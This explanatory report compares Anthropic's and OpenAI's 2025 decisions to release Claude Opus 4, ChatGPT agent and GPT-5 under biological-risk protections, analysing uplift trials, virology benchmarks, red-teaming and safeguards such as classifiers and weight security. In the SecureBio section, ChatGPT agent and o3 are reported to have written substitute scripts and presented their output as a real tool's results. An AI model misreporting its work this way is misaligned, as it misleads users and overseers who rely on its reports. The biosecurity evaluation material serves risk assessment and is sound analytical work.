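# Did AI models reach biological risk thresholds in 2025? Developers' decisions compared with outside evidence

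## The three decisions of 2025 and the thresholds behind them

Large language models learn from very large collections of text, including a good deal of biology. The knowledge that lets a model help a student plan an experiment, or a researcher work out why one failed, might also help someone turn a virus or a bacterium into a weapon. Companies that build the most capable models have written policies about this danger, and each policy sets capability levels at which the company must protect a model more strongly. A biological risk threshold is one of these levels, defined by how much a model could help someone cause severe biological harm.

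Between May and August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model for the first time under the protections tied to the company's biological threshold. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set these thresholds. On 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of security and deployment protections stricter than any it had applied before. On 17 July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code on a user's behalf, and treated it as having High capability in biology and chemistry. It treated the reasoning model in GPT-5, released on 7 August, the same way.

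### What the companies claimed

Readers of the news could easily conclude that the models had crossed the thresholds. In the Fortune article *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, Nolan (2025) wrote that the High classification meant the model could give novices meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats. Further down, the article quoted Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, as saying the company could not be sure of this.

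Neither company claimed that its models had crossed a threshold. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2025), the testing report that accompanied Claude Opus 4, that it could not "clearly rule out ASL-3 risks", and it called the new protections a "precautionary, provisional action". It had ruled out the need for ASL-4, the next level up. It released a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the old ASL-2 protections because it was satisfied that this model fell short of the ASL-3 threshold.

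OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, but that it had chosen to be cautious. Three weeks later, it used almost the same words for GPT-5. The GPT-5 statement covered only gpt-5-thinking, the slower reasoning model, and not gpt-5-main, the fast model that answers most questions.

The two disclaimers differ in strength. Anthropic said it could not rule out that its model had reached the threshold. OpenAI's phrase "no definitive evidence" is compatible with almost any degree of belief short of certainty, and Barak's other remarks suggest that his own belief was fairly strong. He called the risk "very real" and, as Nolan reported, thought that the agent without its safeguards could give advice closer to a specialist's. So it would also be a mistake to take OpenAI's wording to mean that the company had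 found nothing.

### The two thresholds side by side

Anthropic calls its threshold CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It defined the threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May, eight days before the release. OpenAI's High threshold comes from the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April.

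| | Anthropic: CBRN-3 | OpenAI: High (biology and chemistry) |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with a basic technical background, such as a first degree in science or engineering | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background |
| Help with what | Obtaining or making CBRN weapons, and deploying them | Creating known biological or chemical threats |
| How much help | "Significantly" | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance", that is, help the person would not otherwise have had |
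| Compared with what | Online resources at the level of 2023, for someone with money, up to a year and no specialist expertise at the start | Unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group |

Both definitions describe much the same person, someone who has studied at least some science. Both also set the threshold with an adverb or an adjective rather than a number. Anthropic admitted in a footnote that it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold. It keeps a private list of capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its protections.

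Anthropic's policy contains two versions of CBRN-3. In the main text, the model must help people create or obtain weapons *and* deploy them. In the appendix, helping them obtain, produce *or* deploy weapons is enough. A model that helped only with production would therefore meet the appendix's version but not the main text's. Anthropic used the main text's version when it described its tests of Claude Opus 4. OpenAI's wording has a smaller inconsistency. Its framework refers to creating a known *threat*, while its release statements refer to creating severe biological *harm*, and a person could create a known threat without causing severe harm.

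Both companies compare new models with what was available at a fixed date in the past. OpenAI uses 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, and Anthropic uses 2023. They therefore measure how much a person gains over what was available then, rather than over last year's chatbot. This makes sense because, if each company compared every new model only with its predecessor, a long series of small improvements could add up to a large change in risk without any one release seeming to add much. But it also means a model could count as over the threshold while adding almost nothing to what people already have. Anthropic conceded that the comparison with 2023 is hard to make in practice.

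### Uplift, tacit knowledge and helpful-only models

Both definitions are meant to capture uplift, which is how much better a person can do with a model than without it. The same person can't attempt a task twice without the first attempt affecting the second, so researchers compare groups. Anthropic reports the result as a ratio. For example, if the group with the model averaged 40% on a task and the group without it averaged 20%, the uplift would be 2. Uplift is different from knowledge, because a model can outscore specialists on an exam and still give a would-be attacker very little help if the same facts are easy to find by searching or if the attacker's real difficulty lies elsewhere.

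A lack of manual laboratory skill may well be what stops most novices. This skill is a form of tacit knowledge, or know-how that is hard to write down, and people acquire it by practice in a wet lab, where they handle physical biological materials. If it is the main barrier, written tests overstate the danger of a model that can only give advice. In May 2025 Anthropic did not claim to know whether it was. The experts it had surveyed generally thought tacit knowledge was important, though some suspected that its importance as a barrier was overstated. The company was also unsure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the world, and relied on a probabilistic model for its best estimates. Barak argued that the question is serious because materials are easier to obtain for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, so safety depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skill.

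The public version of a model refuses many dangerous requests, which hides what the model could have answered, so testers use a helpful-only model where they can. This is a version without the training to refuse. Under Anthropic's policy, testers must assume that attackers may get around the refusals (a "jailbreak") or steal the model. OpenAI likewise tests versions that hardly ever refuse, and it treats any single measurement as a lower bound because users may later find better ways to draw out a model's abilities. A statement that a model is at or near a threshold therefore describes what the model can do without its safeguards, not what a customer could get out of the product.

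### Ruled out, ruled in, or neither

Anthropic sorts its tests by the conclusion they can support. A rule-out test is meant to show that a model is below a threshold. If the model does badly at a task that a dangerous model should manage, the company can conclude that it does not yet have the capability. Doing well proves much less, because the task is usually narrower than making a weapon. A rule-in test is meant to show that a model is above the threshold, which requires a higher standard of evidence, including consistent performance and, typically, trials with human participants. Most of the tests in 2025 were rule-out tests, as Anthropic said.

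Testing can rule out that a model has reached the threshold, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4, or confirm that it has, which neither company reported for any of these releases. Testing can also be inconclusive, when a model does too well for the company to call it safe but nobody has shown it to be dangerous. This was the result for Claude Opus 4 and, by OpenAI's account, for ChatGPT agent and gpt-5-thinking.

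In a precautionary classification, the developer applies a threshold's protections without having established that the model has reached it. The two companies' policies handle this case differently. Under the RSP, if Anthropic cannot show that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold, it must "act as though the model has surpassed" it, and according to a footnote, this situation might last for a substantial period. The RSP therefore required the stronger protections once Anthropic had failed to rule out CBRN-3, although the company's release announcement stressed that the policy allowed it to err on the side of caution.

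OpenAI had more discretion. Its framework lists three steps the Safety Advisory Group can take: find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research. The list does not include treating a model as High while its status is undecided, but it is open-ended, and the framework provides for work on safeguards to begin once a system "appears likely" to cross the threshold.

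Such a classification can be right even if the model later proves to be below the threshold, because we must judge a precaution by what the developer knew when taking it. Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence available at the time, that the model is above the threshold, *H* the expected harm from releasing such a model with only the old protections, *s* the share of that harm that the new protections would prevent, and *C* the burden they impose, including the legitimate questions they block by mistake. The protections are worth having when *p* × *s* × *H* is greater than *C*. If the harm could be thousands of deaths and the burden is some computing costs and biologists' blocked questions, the protections can be worth having even when *p* is well below one half.

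Without a limit, this argument would justify too much. If *H* is large enough, any *p* above zero will do, and every model ever released should have had the same treatment. The argument is credible only if developers have some evidence that *p* has changed and are willing to report when it has not. Anthropic's handling of Claude Sonnet 4 counts in its favour here. So does its statement that it might remove or adjust the protections if Claude Opus 4 proved to be below the threshold, since this treats them as a precaution rather than a permanent rule.

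Anthropic also gave practical reasons in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025): models take longer to assess the closer they come to a threshold, the company wanted the protections ready before it needed them, and it expected to learn by running them.

### Advance notice

Both companies had said beforehand that this was coming. When Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it judged the model to be far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold for ASL-2. But it noted some improvement on tasks that stand in for steps in making a biological weapon, and said that future models might soon be near or over the threshold. *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Bad Actors Create Bioweapons* (Jackson, 2025) reports that in March Anthropic wrote to the White House urging action on AI security and pointed to those tests.

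OpenAI's notice was more explicit. In its April framework, OpenAI said that its most advanced models could not yet pose severe biological risks, even without safeguards, but that systems with that capability were close. On 18 June, it said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected upcoming models to reach High, though o3, its best reasoning model at the time, remained below that level. OpenAI would not wait for a biological attack before deciding how much protection was enough, and it acknowledged that its assessments relied on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how people would go about making a weapon. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Axios that he expected "some of the successors" of o3 to reach High, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI exec warns of growing risk that AI could aid in biological* (2025).

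These notices make it hard to argue that either company invented its reasons on the day of release. They also weaken the classifications as evidence. After launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic decided to put its next, most advanced model under enhanced protections even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them. Claude Opus 4 would presumably have been released under ASL-3 even with somewhat lower test results. The label alone is therefore little evidence of what the model can do, which has to be judged from the test results.

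### What the classifications set in motion

For Claude Opus 4 the main addition was a set of classifiers, automated filters that read users' requests and the model's answers and block a narrow range of harmful material, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic backed these with slower monitoring, payments to outsiders who report ways past the filters, and more than 100 security controls around the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who had the weights could run the model without any safeguards. OpenAI took similar measures: training the model to withhold detailed instructions, constant monitoring with human review, account suspensions, and security for the weights. It had already put early versions of these on o3. In July, as the LessWrong post *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* pointed out, OpenAI for the first time called a system safe because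 of its safeguards rather than because it lacked dangerous capabilities.

Anthropic made its decision under its 2025 policy, which it has since replaced, beginning with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

There are two questions to answer with evidence from outside the companies, and the answers may differ. The first is whether these models, without their safeguards, would have given novices substantial help towards a biological weapon. Results from 2026 are as relevant to this question as results from 2025. The second is whether it was reasonable to act before anyone knew the answer to the first. That should be judged only on the evidence available when each decision was made, on 22 May, 17 July and 7 August 2025.

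## Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4

In section 7.2 of the Claude 4 system card, Anthropic described ten sets of biological tests. Seven relate to the CBRN-3 threshold and three to whether the models needed ASL-4. The CBRN-3 threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Anthropic ran no tests of its own for these weapons and relied on government partners.

Anthropic tested several versions of both new models during training, and the decision-makers saw the highest score any version reached. The published scores are mostly from the released versions, so some may be lower than those the decision-makers saw.

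| Test | Anthropic's limit | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Where this puts Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with people | Acceptable risk up to 2.8 times the control group's score, significant added risk from 5 times | 2.53 times | 1.70 times | Below the lower limit |
| Expert red-teaming | No number; the experts' judgement | Substantially more risk in parts of the process | Some improvement, too little to increase harm | Nearer the threshold than earlier models |
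| Long-form virology task 1 | Below 50% rules the threshold out, above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% | Above the upper limit |
| Long-form virology task 2 | The same | 72% | 63.5% | Between the limits |
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | 22.1%, the expert average | Above | Above | Above, like Claude 3.7 Sonnet before it |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 | Well below |
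| LAB-Bench, four tasks | Human level on all four | Human level on three | Approaching human level | Below, because of one task |
| Screening test | Completing the whole task | No success | No success | Below |

Anthropic put Opus 4 under ASL-3 and left Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, but the two models fell on the same side of every numerical limit except the 80% limit on the first virology task. Anthropic can't have based the decision on the published limits alone and must have relied heavily on judgement.

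### The planning trial

The planning trial was the only one of these tests that measured uplift directly. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. The other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards, and could use its extended thinking and research tools. Anthropic hired the participants through the contracting firms SepalAI and Mercor. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans against a rubric covering the key steps. When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, compared seven developers in July 2025, it listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic.

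The control group averaged 25% ± 13%, the group with Sonnet 4 averaged 42% ± 11%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63% ± 13%. Anthropic reported an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. (The rounded averages give 1.68 and 2.52.) The Sonnet 4 group used an early version that was probably weaker than the one Anthropic released, so the uplift reported for Sonnet 4 may be too low.

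Anthropic judged that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. The control group averaged 25%, so an uplift of 2.8 times means an average score of 70%, and an uplift of 5 times means 125%. If a perfect plan scores 100%, no model could have reached the upper threshold, however dangerous it was. A fivefold improvement would have been possible only if the control group had averaged 20% or less. Ho and Berg (2025), of the research organisation Epoch AI, pointed this out three weeks after the release in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They acknowledged that scores might be able to exceed 100%, but Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores.

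Anthropic offered an alternative upper limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, which it did not define. The natural reading is the difference between the two averages. On this reading Opus 4's raw uplift was 0.38, and the most any model could have achieved was 0.75, so this limit was out of reach as well. Ho and Berg suggested that Anthropic might instead have divided the difference by the assisted group's score. If *A* is the assisted group's average, *C* the control group's and *u* the ratio *A*/*C*, then

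(*A* − *C*)/*A* = 1 − 1/*u*

and an uplift of 5 times gives exactly 0.8. The match suggests that they guessed correctly. But then the alternative is only the fivefold limit in another form, and just as unreachable. Opus 4's figure would be 0.60, against 0.64 for the lower limit.

In February, when reporting on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic explained that its threat analysis had produced the two ratios for a "real-world" uplift trial, which would also reflect tacit knowledge, access to materials and persistence. In such a trial, the chance of success without a model might be tiny, so a model could multiply it by five. Anthropic applied similar limits to written plans and called this conservative, because a written plan leaves out much of what makes the real task hard. This is reasonable for the lower limit, but it has the opposite effect for the upper limit, which no model can reach and which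 therefore can't identify a dangerous one.

The February report had a second pair of limits that Anthropic had set in advance. An average of 80% in the assisted group would indicate ASL-3 capabilities, and an average below 50% would suggest that several key steps were wrong. Anthropic did not repeat these limits in May. The group assisted by Opus 4 averaged 63%, which is between the two limits and fits an inconclusive verdict better than the ratio does.

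### How precise the ratio is

Anthropic could have called an uplift of 2.53 acceptable under its own lower limit, but it decided that the result was "sufficiently close" to the limit that it could not rule out ASL-3. The decision is easy to defend because the groups were so small. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same 63% would have given an uplift of 2.86, and two groups of eight or ten people can easily differ by three points by chance.

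How much luck there might be depends on the meaning of "±", which Anthropic does not explain in its account of the trial. It could be the standard deviation (how widely individual scores varied), the standard error (how uncertain the average is) or a 95% confidence interval. A rough calculation, assuming nine people in each group, gives these 95% ranges for Opus 4's uplift:

- about 1.7 to 3.6 if "±" is the standard deviation
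- about 1.4 to 4.4 if it is already a 95% interval
- about 0.8 to 7.5 if it is the standard error

All three ranges include 2.8, so the trial can't show whether the true figure is above or below it. The last range also includes 5, as well as 1, which would mean no uplift. So unless "±" is the standard error, the trial is fairly good evidence that Opus 4 helped people write better plans.

The grading adds further uncertainty. In February, Anthropic reported an uplift of about 2.1 times for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With the model, outside participants' scores rose from 24% to 50%, and those of Anthropic's own employees from 27% to 57%. By May, Deloitte had updated its rubric, and the figure for the same model was 1.53. The revision lowered the result by more than half a point, about twice the distance between Opus 4 and the lower limit. A limit of 2.8 can hardly mean the same thing under both rubrics,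 though the new one isn't necessarily worse.

All the participants in the trial, with or without Claude, made critical failures in their plans, so nobody wrote a workable one. People with the Claude 4 models made substantially fewer of these failures, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025). The model evidently brought them closer to a workable plan.

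### The long virology tasks

In two other tests, the model worked through a long task with software tools and no human partner. Anthropic developed them with Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the contractor Signature Science. Each test combined design work on a computer with writing laboratory protocols. A score below 50% would rule out the model having reached the threshold, a score above 80% would count towards concluding that it had, and a score in between would require more evaluation.

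Opus 4 scored 83% on the first task and 72% on the second. The first score is above Anthropic's rule-in limit, which makes it the strongest published result pointing towards the threshold. Anthropic wrote only that the two scores increased its level of concern. It had some reason not to conclude more, because CBRN-3 is about what people can do with a model, and one task that a model performs alone can't establish that.

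The scores are also generous, because they reflect the best of five attempts. This is sensible in a test meant to rule a capability out, since an attacker can try repeatedly, but the attacker must also recognise which attempt is correct. Anthropic made this point about a creative biology test, where Opus 4 averaged 45% but reached 81% counting the best of 30 attempts at each question. It treated the average as the more faithful measure there, because an attacker couldn't check the answers. If the same is true of the virology tasks, 83% overstates the help a novice would get.

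Most of the improvement over earlier models was in the design work, which happens entirely on a computer, where a novice's lack of manual skill matters least. In August, Anthropic published separate scores for design and protocols in its report on the updated model Opus 4.1. Opus 4 had scored 98% for design and 85% for protocols on the first task, and 91% and 79% on the second. Multiplying the two scores for each task gives almost exactly the overall score, so Anthropic seems to have required a model to do well at both parts.

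Anthropic's treatment of Sonnet 4 is harder to explain. The model scored 55% and 63.5%, so neither task ruled the threshold out. Anthropic observed that the model was still below the *rule-in* limit, but the rule-out limit was the relevant one because Anthropic meant to rule the model out. Anthropic wrote in its report on the new protections that Sonnet 4's improvements "did not approach the ASL-3 thresholds of concern", which is difficult to reconcile with a score of 63.5% on a test whose rule-out limit is 50%.

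Comparing Sonnet 4 with the previous model doesn't resolve this. Anthropic described Sonnet 4 as slightly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on these tasks, but in February it had reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.7% on a similar task, higher than Sonnet 4 scored on either of these tasks. Anthropic had presumably changed the task or the scoring in between.

### Questions with known answers

VCT is a benchmark on troubleshooting virology experiments. Anthropic set its limit at 22.1%, the average score of expert virologists, and both new models passed it. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already passed the expert average in February, and a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had passed it earlier. This result can't explain why Opus 4 needed stronger protections than its predecessors.

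Anthropic concluded that VCT was saturated, meaning that models now score too high for it to be informative. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, because the best score they knew of was 43.8%, by OpenAI's o3. They were right that the benchmark could still distinguish between models, but a limit set at the expert average was no longer useful. Anthropic could have chosen a higher one. Its limit in February had been stricter, requiring consistent expert-level performance in every subfield.

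The 33 knowledge questions relate more directly to the danger. Deloitte staff wrote them about biological weapons, and outside experts graded the answers by hand. Anthropic set the limit at matching or beating people with relevant doctorates on 27 questions. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each beat them on 17, and Anthropic reported a score of 18 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4, the model that caused the alarm, therefore did no better than the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This is the clearest reassuring evidence, though Anthropic considered the scores unreliable because of the manual grading. Beating specialists on about half of such questions is also not obviously a low score.

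LAB-Bench, a public benchmark from the research organisation FutureHouse, covers more ordinary laboratory biology. Anthropic used four of its tasks and set the limit at human level on all four. Opus 4 reached human level on questions about protocols, DNA sequences and cloning. It stayed below the limit only because it fell well short on interpreting figures, which many people with a science degree can do without help. In February, Anthropic had already declared LAB-Bench saturated and no longer valid for ruling out the threshold.

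High scores on LAB-Bench are also weak evidence of danger. Ho and Berg noted that its protocol questions ask a model to find errors that the benchmark's makers inserted into public protocols. A real attacker could look up the correct version.

On SecureBio's screening test, no model completed the whole task. In August Anthropic corrected an error in the display of some partial scores, but the correction did not change that result.

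### Expert red-teamers

Deloitte staff with long experience in biosecurity spent three days questioning the models, including helpful-only versions. This kind of red-teaming doesn't produce a score, so the experts wrote a report on whether releasing the model without ASL-3 protections would meaningfully increase the risk. That question is closer to the one Anthropic had to answer than anything a benchmark measures.

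For Opus 4, they reported substantially more risk in certain parts of the process of acquiring a weapon. For Sonnet 4, they saw some improvement but not enough to increase harm. Several outside testers also told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently from any model they had previously tested". But Opus 4 did poorly in other key parts of the process, and both models made critical errors that would have stopped "many actors" from succeeding. In February, Anthropic had written that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's errors would have prevented success, without limiting the claim to "many" actors. The new wording leaves open the possibility that some people could have worked around the errors, though the change may only reflect careful drafting.

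Anthropic did not publish the experts' reports, or say how many experts took part or how much they agreed. These omissions matter because the experts' judgement is one of the few results that clearly separates Opus 4 from Sonnet 4.

### Ruling out ASL-4

The ASL-4 threshold concerns substantial help to state programmes with moderate resources, and Anthropic had to show that Opus 4 was below it before releasing the model under ASL-3. The evidence on this threshold was more consistent. Opus 4 averaged 45% on creative biology, close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 41%. All the models scored clearly below the rule-out limit on four of six short computational biology tasks. Anthropic suspected that some higher scores on the other two came from material the models had already seen or could look up. One expert who spent two days with helpful-only versions thought Opus 4 was unlikely to help specialists to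 a very worrying degree.

None of these tests is strong evidence by itself. Anthropic called the creative biology result weak evidence, partly because the test had no measured human baseline. But all of these tests indicated that Opus 4 had made little progress towards ASL-4, whereas the tests for CBRN-3 gave conflicting results.

### What an outsider cannot check

Anthropic withheld some of its limits and results as too sensitive to publish, although it gave the full assessment to its red-teaming and testing partners. It also withheld Deloitte's rubric, so outside readers can't tell whether a plan that scores 63% is nearly workable or is missing the hardest step. Ho and Berg, who thought the ASL-3 precaution was largely justified, accepted that some secrecy was necessary to avoid helping attackers, but they doubted that this could explain all the omissions. A test's maximum score, for example,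 seems harmless to publish.

The more important omission is the probabilistic model that Anthropic used to estimate what a test result means for real attempts. The model matters because the same trial result is compatible with very different amounts of real uplift. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack had ten independent steps, all of which had to succeed, and that each group's average in the trial was its chance of getting each step right. The chance of complete success would be about one in a million for the control group and about one in a hundred for the group with Opus 4, an uplift of roughly 10,000 times. If one of the steps instead required a manual skill that no novice can learn from text, the chance would be close to zero for both groups, and the better plans would make no practical difference.

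Anthropic's model presumably contains assumptions somewhere between these extremes. How serious an uplift of 2.53 is depends on those assumptions, which probably also explain why the limits were 2.8 and 5. Outsiders can check the division that produced 2.53, but not the assumptions.

On their own, the published results justify Anthropic's statement that it could not rule out CBRN-3 for Opus 4. The long virology tasks and the red-teaming support it most, and the planning trial supports it too, but less precisely. The results do not show that the model had reached the threshold, because every plan contained critical failures and none of the tests took place in a wet lab. They are least convincing as a reason to clear Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released under the weaker protections even though two of its virology scores were above Anthropic's own rule-out limit.

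## OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

Several outside testers told Anthropic that Claude Opus 4 was unlike any model they had tested before. OpenAI gave almost the opposite reason for treating ChatGPT agent as High. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the model as an incremental improvement on its predecessors, which OpenAI said were "already on the cusp" of High capability. OpenAI argued that recent gains might each look minor but could together take a model across the threshold.

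### The argument from small gains

OpenAI's argument guards against overlooking small gains that add up over several releases. Suppose a company's tests can't reliably detect a gain of less than five points, and each new model is four points better than the last. Comparing each model with the one before it would show no clear change, yet after five releases the total gain would be 20 points. If the company kept the old classification whenever it saw no clear change, it would never strengthen its protections.

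A fixed limit would guard against it too. If OpenAI had announced that 60% on a certain test counted as High, everyone could have seen when small gains eventually took its models past that score. Without a limit, the argument fits any model that is slightly better than one near the threshold. It could have justified the change one release earlier or later, and OpenAI named no result that would have led it to leave ChatGPT agent below High.

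The argument does depend on one thing that outsiders can check, which is whether ChatGPT agent was any better than o3.

### Results against human scores

OpenAI compared the agent with earlier models and with people. For the troubleshooting questions on virology and laboratory protocols, it tested a helpful-only version of the agent with web access. The table also covers gpt-5-thinking, which OpenAI reported on three weeks later.

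| Test | Human scores | ChatGPT agent | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions | Average of 40% in July; median expert 22.1% on a harder version in August | Above 40%, but no higher than earlier models | Above 22.1% |
| Open-ended ProtocolQA, 108 questions | Median expert 42%, consensus of experts 54% | Below both, but the highest of any model | Below both, and below ChatGPT agent |
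| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80th-percentile expert 63%, consensus of experts 80% | Between the two | Between the two, and below o3 |
| TroubleshootingBench, 156 questions | 80th-percentile expert 36.4% | Not among the July tests | The highest, one point above o3 |

The virology result doesn't support OpenAI's argument. The agent did no better than earlier models. Every model scored above the human average, even GPT-4o, a 2024 model that OpenAI had not treated as High, so that average can't mark the point at which models become dangerous.

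ProtocolQA is the part of LAB-Bench about errors inserted into published protocols. OpenAI removed the multiple-choice options so that the model had to come up with the answer. It gave the same questions to 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of wet-lab experience. ChatGPT agent scored higher than any other model but lower than the typical scientist.

The margins on this test are small, so how OpenAI handles leaked answers can change whether a model scores above the median expert. A model with web access may find an answer online instead of working it out. OpenAI had earlier reported a score of 43% for o3 with web access, just above the median expert. When it removed more of the leaked answers, o3 fell below the median. Removing them makes sense if the aim is to measure reasoning. It also fits OpenAI's use of 2021 as a baseline, because people could already search for published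 protocols then.

The results of the tacit knowledge test look more worrying. OpenAI wrote the test with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents, and never published it, so models could not have seen the answers. Some questions require knowing the researchers in a field or tracking down the right authors, and others require having tried the procedure. Every model scored above the 80th-percentile expert, which should cause concern if most novices are stopped by a lack of tacit knowledge. But the questions are multiple choice, and picking out a practical tip from a list is easier than offering it unprompted to someone whose experiment has failed. The test also can't measure manual skill, and it does not distinguish the agent from o3, which still had the highest score in August.

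OpenAI used another set of questions on five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. One of its older models graded the long answers against a rubric, after OpenAI had checked that model's grading against a biosecurity expert's. ChatGPT agent and o3 with web access both scored above 20% at every stage. OpenAI gave no human score for comparison, so it is hard to know whether 20% is high.

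To test for the Critical level, the next one up, experts from Signature Science examined whether the agent could help design new biological weapons. They found that it summarised the published literature well but gave no significant help beyond existing resources in designing threats that were new, feasible and dangerous. They rated none of its attempts as Critical.

Of these tests, only ProtocolQA shows the agent clearly ahead of o3. Most of the evidence for an incremental improvement came from SecureBio.

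### SecureBio's assessment of ChatGPT agent

Eight members of SecureBio's AI group tested a helpful-only version by hand, through the ChatGPT website. They found it better than o3 at tasks that required finding and combining several sources, and roughly as capable at other tasks. They thought this strength gave it some new capabilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious user.

SecureBio mostly used questions chosen for their difficulty. "Hard" questions were those o3 had answered correctly in at most three of ten attempts, and "control" questions were those o3 and other leading models always got right. At least one human expert had answered each question correctly. On VCT, the agent answered the 10 control questions correctly and failed on the 15 hard ones, as o3 did.

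SecureBio also tested the agent on ten questions from each of two unpublished benchmarks, one on human pathogens and one on molecular biology. The product appeared to change during this testing. The agent began answering after a single step of about 15 seconds instead of searching and reasoning at length, and it scored below o3. These results are therefore weak evidence of what the agent could do when it worked normally.

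The clearest improvement was on World-Class Biology, a very difficult benchmark that SecureBio built with highly experienced biologists. SecureBio selected ten questions that depended mainly on searching the literature and that o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5 correct answers over ten runs. If o3 had a 15% chance on each question, it would get four or more right in about one run in twenty, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the agent's score but can't be ruled out.

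SecureBio had also picked these questions to show the difference that searching makes. o3 scored 15% on the ten selected questions, but about 44% on the whole benchmark in results that OpenAI published in August. The agent's result is good evidence that it was better at searching the literature, but does not show how much better it was at biology in general.

The agent's results on computer-based tasks were uneven. It wrote nearly perfect code for a common DNA design task. It partly completed a task related to obtaining a pathogen, getting past an error that had stopped most earlier models. When it could not install a protein design tool, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's results. o3 had done the same after similar failures. A specialist might notice this, but a novice probably wouldn't and could waste a lot of time on invented results.

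Finally, two virologists, with six and ten years of hands-on experience with highly dangerous human viruses, spent about ten hours questioning the agent. They found that it gave more accurate citations than earlier models, which made obscure publications easier to reach. It could also handle a long request in one go, covering background science, experimental design and practical advice. They thought this offered a clearer route to harm.

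SecureBio's findings support OpenAI's claim of an incremental improvement, mostly in finding and assembling published information. How much this adds to uplift depends on whether the user already knows which papers to look for, as a virologist does. A novice doesn't, and in 2021 had no tool that would find the papers and combine their information.

### The seven invited experts

OpenAI also invited seven people with backgrounds in biosafety and biosecurity to use a helpful-only version of the agent for three to five hours each and fill in a survey. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a scale from 1 to 10. They judged its answers to questions to be close to the level of a specialist. It did worse on tasks that required tools, partly because of incomplete responses and technical faults.

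The experts thought ChatGPT agent could help people substantially, and that graduate students and researchers from other fields would benefit most because they already had laboratory experience and judgement. It might reduce days of research to minutes. An inexperienced user, such as an undergraduate with some knowledge of biology, would still need practical skill and the ability to tell good advice from bad. The agent got some details wrong, and the experts thought these errors could set back even a semi-experienced person by months and cost thousands of dollars.

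On a strict reading, this is evidence against High. OpenAI's definition of a novice fits the undergraduate better than the graduate student with laboratory experience. But a mistake that delays a project by several months does not necessarily end it. Such a delay would matter a great deal under Anthropic's threshold, which allows the would-be attacker up to a year. OpenAI's definition of High has no time limit, and the experts thought the real threat would come from a resourceful novice who was willing to persist. Whether ChatGPT agent met the definition therefore depends partly on how much persistence one assumes, which OpenAI did not specify.

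The survey is limited because seven people rated tasks they had attempted themselves, nobody did the same tasks without the agent for comparison, and experts had to guess how much a novice would benefit.

### A controlled test with novices

OpenAI ran a controlled test with novices, which it reported with its safeguards rather than with its assessment of what the model could do. A contractor recruited people with backgrounds in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, but not in biology. They had at least a day to get used to ChatGPT agent. Each then took two one-hour written quizzes, with 10 to 15 long-answer questions on making a known biological agent. For one quiz they had search engines and other resources but no language model, and for the other they also had ChatGPT agent.

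| Quiz topic | Without ChatGPT agent | With ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| A toxin | 44.7% ± 4.3% (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9% (48 people) |
| A bacterium | 37.8% ± 7.4% (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7% (33 people) |

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI explained that "±" meant a 95% confidence interval. People using the agent scored 5.8 points higher on one quiz and 0.9 points lower on the other. These differences correspond to ratios of 1.13 and 0.98, far below the 2.53 that Anthropic reported for its planning trial.

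OpenAI had designed the test to detect a large effect, which it defined as Cohen's *d* of 0.6:

*d* = (average with the agent − average without it) / standard deviation of individual scores

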